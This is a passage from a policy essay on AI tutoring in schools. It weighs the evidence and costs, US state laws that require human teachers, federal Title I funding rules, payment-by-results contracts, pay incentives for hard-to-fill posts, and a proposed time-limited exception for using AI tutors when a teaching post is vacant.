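The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, while Wang and colleagues cite at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme. But pupils can pass a quiz at the end of a lesson and later forget the material, and their scores on the end-of-year test did not rise significantly. The trial was a poor test of lasting gains, because it was short and pupils kept switching between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year might add 0.024 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th to the 51st percentile. The National Student Support Accelerator concludes that the strongest results so far come from AI built for human tutors, but this trial is the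 only supporting result it describes.

The best objection is that districts have a reason to hire cheaper tutors if a tool helps weak tutors most. Lower-rated tutors with the tool did about as well as higher-rated tutors without it. But pupils would still have a person to talk to, so this would be a smaller loss than replacing the tutor with software.

A more practical problem is that districts still have to pay the tutors, and software that makes tutors better doesn't help a district that can't afford them. FEV Tutor closed in January 2025, eight months after the trial ended. Charles County Public Schools, a Maryland district that used the company, learned of the closure over a weekend and had to look for other tutoring.

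### Practice with an adult in the room

Schools can also limit AI tutoring to timetabled sessions with an adult present. NSSA cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a maths platform, in which 41% never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use, so pupils' use depended in large part on how adults organised the work. NSSA advises schools to protect time for AI tutoring as they would for human tutoring, with at least three sessions and 90 minutes a week for ten weeks or more.

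The facilitators in Uttar Pradesh showed how much a protected slot can achieve, and the American programme that alternated tutors with software showed that the adult can also teach. On the earlier assumptions, one facilitator for every 25 pupils, plus a licence and a device for each pupil, costs $165 per pupil per year, and the facilitator is the main cost.

These sessions need space in the timetable, however. If they replace a maths lesson, a design meant to keep adults in the room reduces teaching. Schools can hold them during study hall instead, as in Ghana, but some have no spare time.

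Software can also alert an adult when a pupil is stuck, as Suppes proposed in 1966. There is little direct evidence on alerts alone. The human tutors in the British trial of LearnLM often stepped in, but they read every message rather than waiting for an alert. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that several tutors said they had learned new ways of teaching from the AI. This suggests that supervising the AI can also train tutors.

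Alerts work only if the adult has time to answer them. Suppose 25 pupils practise for half an hour, each gets badly stuck once, and each needs two minutes of help. Together they need 50 minutes of help in a 30-minute session, so one adult can help only 15 of them. The adult also has to know the maths. A school that wants its alerts answered therefore can't save much by putting one untrained supervisor in charge of a large room.

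### Laws that require a human teacher

Several American states have passed laws to stop AI from replacing teachers, but most of these laws would not stop a school from leaving a post empty. California started with its community colleges (two-year public colleges). The California Legislature's *AB 2370* (2024) requires the instructor of record, who is officially responsible for a course, to be a qualified person. An earlier version would also have barred colleges from using AI to replace teaching staff. In 2026 the state passed a similar law for California State University, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. Labour unions, which have an interest in protecting jobs as well as teaching, sponsored that bill.

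Since January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* has barred community colleges from using AI in place of a faculty member as the "sole source of instruction". A college could probably comply by having a lecturer teach a few classes and leaving the rest to software. One opponent in the legislature called the bill too vague to work, according to The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*.

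California's new law gives human teaching only limited protection. EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that it takes effect in January 2027. The California Legislature's *AB 2148* (2026) only defines a public school employee or contractor as a natural person. A school therefore can't name a chatbot as its physics teacher, but it can still leave the post empty and buy chatbot licences, because the law doesn't require it to employ anyone and a licence is not an employee. The original bill would also have let teachers refuse to use education technology, according to the California Assembly Education Committee, but legislators narrowed it because they worried about how it would work in practice.

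Idaho's law is potentially stronger. The Idaho Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework* (2026) requires the state to write rules ensuring that no generative AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher". The state board approved rules in August, but Idaho Education News' *State Board roundup* (2026) reports that legislators must still accept them before they can apply in 2027–28. The law's effect will depend on whether leaving a teaching post vacant counts as replacing a teacher. It also covers only generative AI, so a school could still put pupils on older packaged courses like those used for online credit recovery.

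The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) puts an educator in charge of every AI tool used in teaching. It also requires a school employee to review the AI's output before the school uses it in instruction or feedback. Read literally, this would rule out a live AI tutor unless someone approved each message, as the tutors did in the LearnLM trial. Approving each message would keep a person involved but remove most of the savings. If schools instead decide that a teacher only has to check the software before term starts, the requirement will change very little.

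Rules about parents' consent could protect human teaching indirectly. Oklahoma lets parents opt their children out of AI tools, and schools must still teach those children the core content. Florida's rule is stricter because parents must opt in before their children use AI teaching tools (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). A school that wanted software to teach a whole maths course would need another way to teach children whose parents hadn't given permission. But a pupil may miss useful extra practice because a parent never saw the form.

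More laws may follow. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 state bills on AI in classroom teaching by June, of which 11 had become law. A South Carolina bill would bar AI from replacing licensed teachers in core lessons or grading. Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Lawmaker Proposes AI Instructors Ban in Charters* describes a bill that would stop charter schools from using AI as the main instructor. News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026) reports a proposal much like California's law. These measures cost a state almost nothing, but they provide no money to hire anyone. Most concern classroom teachers, so they would do little for human tutors, whom schools can replace more easily.

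### Federal money and the empty post

American schools also have to follow a federal rule called "supplement, not supplant". It applies to Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, and is meant to stop districts from using federal money to replace their own. Since the law changed in 2015, districts have had to show that the way they share out state and local money doesn't give a school less because it gets Title I money.

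A district would break the rule if it gave a poor school four maths posts instead of five because Title I was paying for an AI tutor. It probably would not break the rule if it gave the school five posts and left one empty. Suppose the district keeps the $80,000 that the fifth teacher would have cost, while the school spends $7,500 of Title I money on AI licences for 500 pupils. If every school loses the pay for its empty posts, the district's funding method treats Title I schools the same as the rest. But poorer schools have more empty posts. If the district's poorer schools have four vacancies and its richer schools have one, the method takes $320,000 from the poorer schools and $80,000 from the richer ones.

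The rule before 2015 might have done better. It generally presumed a violation if federal money paid for something the district had paid for itself the year before, and an auditor could have argued that the teacher and the AI tutor both provided maths teaching. But districts had to justify individual purchases, and some avoided useful spending for fear of breaking the rule.

Title I also requires districts to provide comparable services in poorer schools and other schools, which districts often show by comparing pupil-staff ratios. A long vacancy would raise a school's ratio if districts counted only filled posts. But they can ignore unpredictable staff changes after the school year begins, so if a teacher leaves in October, the figures may not change until the following year. A simple improvement would be to let the school keep the salary for an empty post, provided it spends the money on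 human teaching.

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education said that schools could use federal grants for "AI-enhanced high-impact tutoring", as long as they followed the rules of each grant. The State of North Dakota's *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education* summarises the guidance as covering both tutoring software and combinations of AI with human tutors. It also includes the principle that AI should support educators and not replace them. According to a separate department announcement, states can set aside up to 3% of their Title I money for services such as tutoring. This money would help pay for human or AI tutors.

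The government has since gone from permitting AI to encouraging it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), published in April, made AI in education a priority for grants. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that this is a preference officials can add to existing grant competitions, not a mandate or a new programme. The preference still gives a district short of money a reason to put AI in its application. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* recommends checking whether schools are ready before distributing money for AI. The same check could cover who will supervise the pupils and whether any teaching post is empty.

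### Paying for results

Districts now often pay for access to AI tutoring, but they could pay according to how much pupils use it or learn from it. K-12 Dive reported that the 112 schools in Indiana's 2023–24 state AI tutoring programme used it less than they had said they would. This was partly because the state launched it quickly and some schools finished their training late.

Suppose a district buys 1,000 licences at $15 each, and only 5% of pupils reach the recommended time, as on the maths platform that NSSA describes. The district has spent $15,000, or $300 for each pupil who used the software as intended. If it paid only for those 50 pupils at the same price, its bill would fall to $750. The company would then have to help schools organise sessions, charge a much higher price, or leave.

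But paying for use would reward companies for taking up more of the school day. An AI company would earn more if pupils used its tutor in lessons as well as in study hall, even if the extra hours taught them nothing. A district can limit this by paying for a fixed number of minutes a week and not counting any that replace lessons.

Paying for learning avoids that incentive but is harder to do fairly. Schools choose pupils for tutoring because they scored badly, and some of those pupils just had a bad day. They will do better next time without help, so a district that pays for every improvement will pay partly for luck. The district needs a comparison group, such as pupils it assigned to a waiting list by lottery.

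In 1970–71, the US federal government paid six companies according to how much they raised the reading and maths scores of struggling pupils, most of them poor, in 18 districts. Overall, the pupils did no better than similar pupils in ordinary classes. In an earlier project in Texarkana, a company had taught pupils some of the questions on the test that would determine its pay.

Human tutoring companies already face demands for results, which Varsity Tutors for Schools could not meet. If districts require proof of results from human tutors but buy AI tutors by the licence, they will give AI an advantage. Payment by results would be fairest if it used the same test for both.

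### Higher pay for hard-to-fill posts

Extra pay deals more directly with the teacher shortage that makes software tempting. The Talent Transfer Initiative, a federally funded trial in ten American districts, offered teachers with excellent records $20,000 over two years to move to a low-scoring school. It filled nearly nine in ten of its target posts. Primary pupils scored 4 to 10 percentile points higher than pupils whose schools had filled the post in the usual way, but middle school pupils showed no gain.

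For a primary class of 25, $10,000 a year is $400 per pupil. If the gain is 0.1 to 0.25 SD, that works out to $1,600 to $4,000 per SD, less than intensive tutoring costs. An ordinary pay supplement would probably achieve less, because recruitment for the trial was limited to the best teachers and most of those approached did not move.

Extra pay can also be an expensive way to keep teachers, since a school has to pay those who would have stayed anyway. North Carolina once paid some teachers in its high-poverty or low-scoring schools an extra $1,800 a year, and their turnover fell by about 17%. In a school with 50 teachers that normally loses eight a year, a similar scheme would cost $90,000 a year and prevent between one and two departures, at about $66,000 each.

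The best objection to both schemes is that they move teachers without adding to their number. If a teacher leaves a school in a comfortable suburb for a poor school, the suburban school has a vacancy. That is often a good trade, because richer schools attract applicants more easily, but it won't help much if a whole state is short of physics teachers. Pay then has to rise enough to bring new people into teaching, which costs more than moving existing teachers.

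### Help for small districts

Poorer American public schools have done slightly less to organise themselves around AI, partly because of district size. Small districts could share the work of choosing software, writing rules and training staff. If this work costs $60,000, a district with 1,200 pupils would pay $50 per pupil. If twelve districts of that size shared it, each would pay about $4 per pupil.

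States already do this for tutoring. The National Student Support Accelerator counted 24 states in 2024–25 that approved tutoring companies or helped districts buy from them, and 25 that gave technical advice. Nearly half of states also fund tutoring through grants or their school finance formulas, according to its *COVID Relief Funds are Gone, But More States Commit to High-Impact Tutoring*.

Virginia is starting a $2 million AI programme that gives priority to high-poverty and rural districts, among others. It requires districts to train teachers and measure the effects on learning, teachers' workload and equity, according to the law firm Williams Mullen.

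Shared support could make it easier to buy AI without making it easier to hire anyone. Under Virginia's measures, replacing teachers might even register as a success, because a teacher's workload falls when software takes over some of the lessons. States could also employ shared staff, such as a physics teacher who works in four small districts or a team of tutors for rural schools.

### Counting the time adults spend teaching

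Substitution can go unnoticed because schools report how many teachers they have but not how much those teachers teach. The most useful new statistic would be how much teaching pupils get from adults each week, published for every school alongside its share of poor pupils.

Counting minutes alone would be misleading. Suppose a class of 24 has a one-hour lesson, and the school can organise it in three ways.

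| What happens in the hour | Minutes each pupil spends with the teacher | Pupils in the group | Teacher's time per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher takes the whole class | 60 | 24 | 2.5 minutes |
| Pupils use an AI tutor while the teacher takes groups of six in turn | 15 | 6 | 2.5 minutes |
| Pupils use an AI tutor while the teacher marks | 0 | None | 0 minutes |

The school has the same number of teachers per pupil in every row. In the second row, pupils get three-quarters fewer minutes of teaching, but each pupil's share of the teacher's time is unchanged because the groups are smaller. Dividing the minutes by group size gives this share, which falls to zero in the third row. Schools should publish both the minutes and each pupil's share, and report qualified teachers separately from tutors and facilitators.

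This would be fairly cheap, because schools already have timetables and would mainly need to record which lessons use software. A head could count a teacher marking at the back of the room as teaching, but inspectors could check by comparing a sample of timetables with the AI tutor's records, which show when a whole class was logged on. The statistic wouldn't measure quality, since an hour with a terrible teacher counts the same as an hour with a good one. It would show whether poorer schools were replacing human teaching, but finding out whether their pupils suffered would still require trials or test scores.

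### A ban with an exception that expires

All of the laws on human teachers could hurt pupils when a school really can't find a teacher. If it can't find one for physics, for example, a strict ban on AI replacement may leave its pupils with a supply teacher who knows no physics, or with no physics course, when an AI tutor could be much better than either. But an open-ended exception for shortages would reward schools for staying short of teachers.

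Suppose a maths teacher costs $80,000 a year and teaches five classes of 25. If the post is vacant, the school can instead hire a facilitator at $25 an hour for five hours a day over 180 days, which costs $22,500, and buy 125 AI tutor licences for $1,875. The school then saves $55,625 a year. This gives the head a strong reason not to try very hard to fill the post in the spring, even if they honestly tried and failed to find a teacher in September.

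A better rule would allow the software but remove the saving.

1. Every course has a qualified teacher who leads most of its lessons.
2. If a school advertises a post at competitive pay and no qualified person applies, it may use an AI tutor for up to a year, with another adult in the room.
3. The school keeps the unspent salary and must use it for human teaching, such as a part-time tutor, a remote specialist or a bonus for the next applicant.
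4. It tells parents, and publishes how many pupils are affected and for how long.
5. To renew the exception, it has to advertise again at higher pay. After two years the exception ends, and the state has to send a teacher or pay whatever it takes to hire one.

Under this rule, the $55,625 would be available to attract a teacher. This is more than five times the yearly bonus in the Talent Transfer Initiative. The permission to leave the post empty would expire after the two years, but pupils could keep using the software.

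The last step is the most expensive and the easiest to criticise. A state might not find a teacher at any reasonable salary, and legislators could extend the deadline, as governments often do. But they would have to do so publicly, which is harder than letting a job advertisement lapse. The rule would also need to cover tutoring programmes. Otherwise, a district could comply by keeping its teachers and replacing its human tutors with AI.

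This version would not work in Malawi, where the government may not have budgeted a salary for the missing teacher. Making tablets depend on a vacancy procedure would just deny them to classes of 100. A national condition would work better there. The government and the donors who pay for the tablets could agree on a target for pupils per teacher that gets stricter over time, and publish progress towards it each year. If the government missed the target, children would keep their tablets, and donors would put more of their next grant into training and paying teachers.
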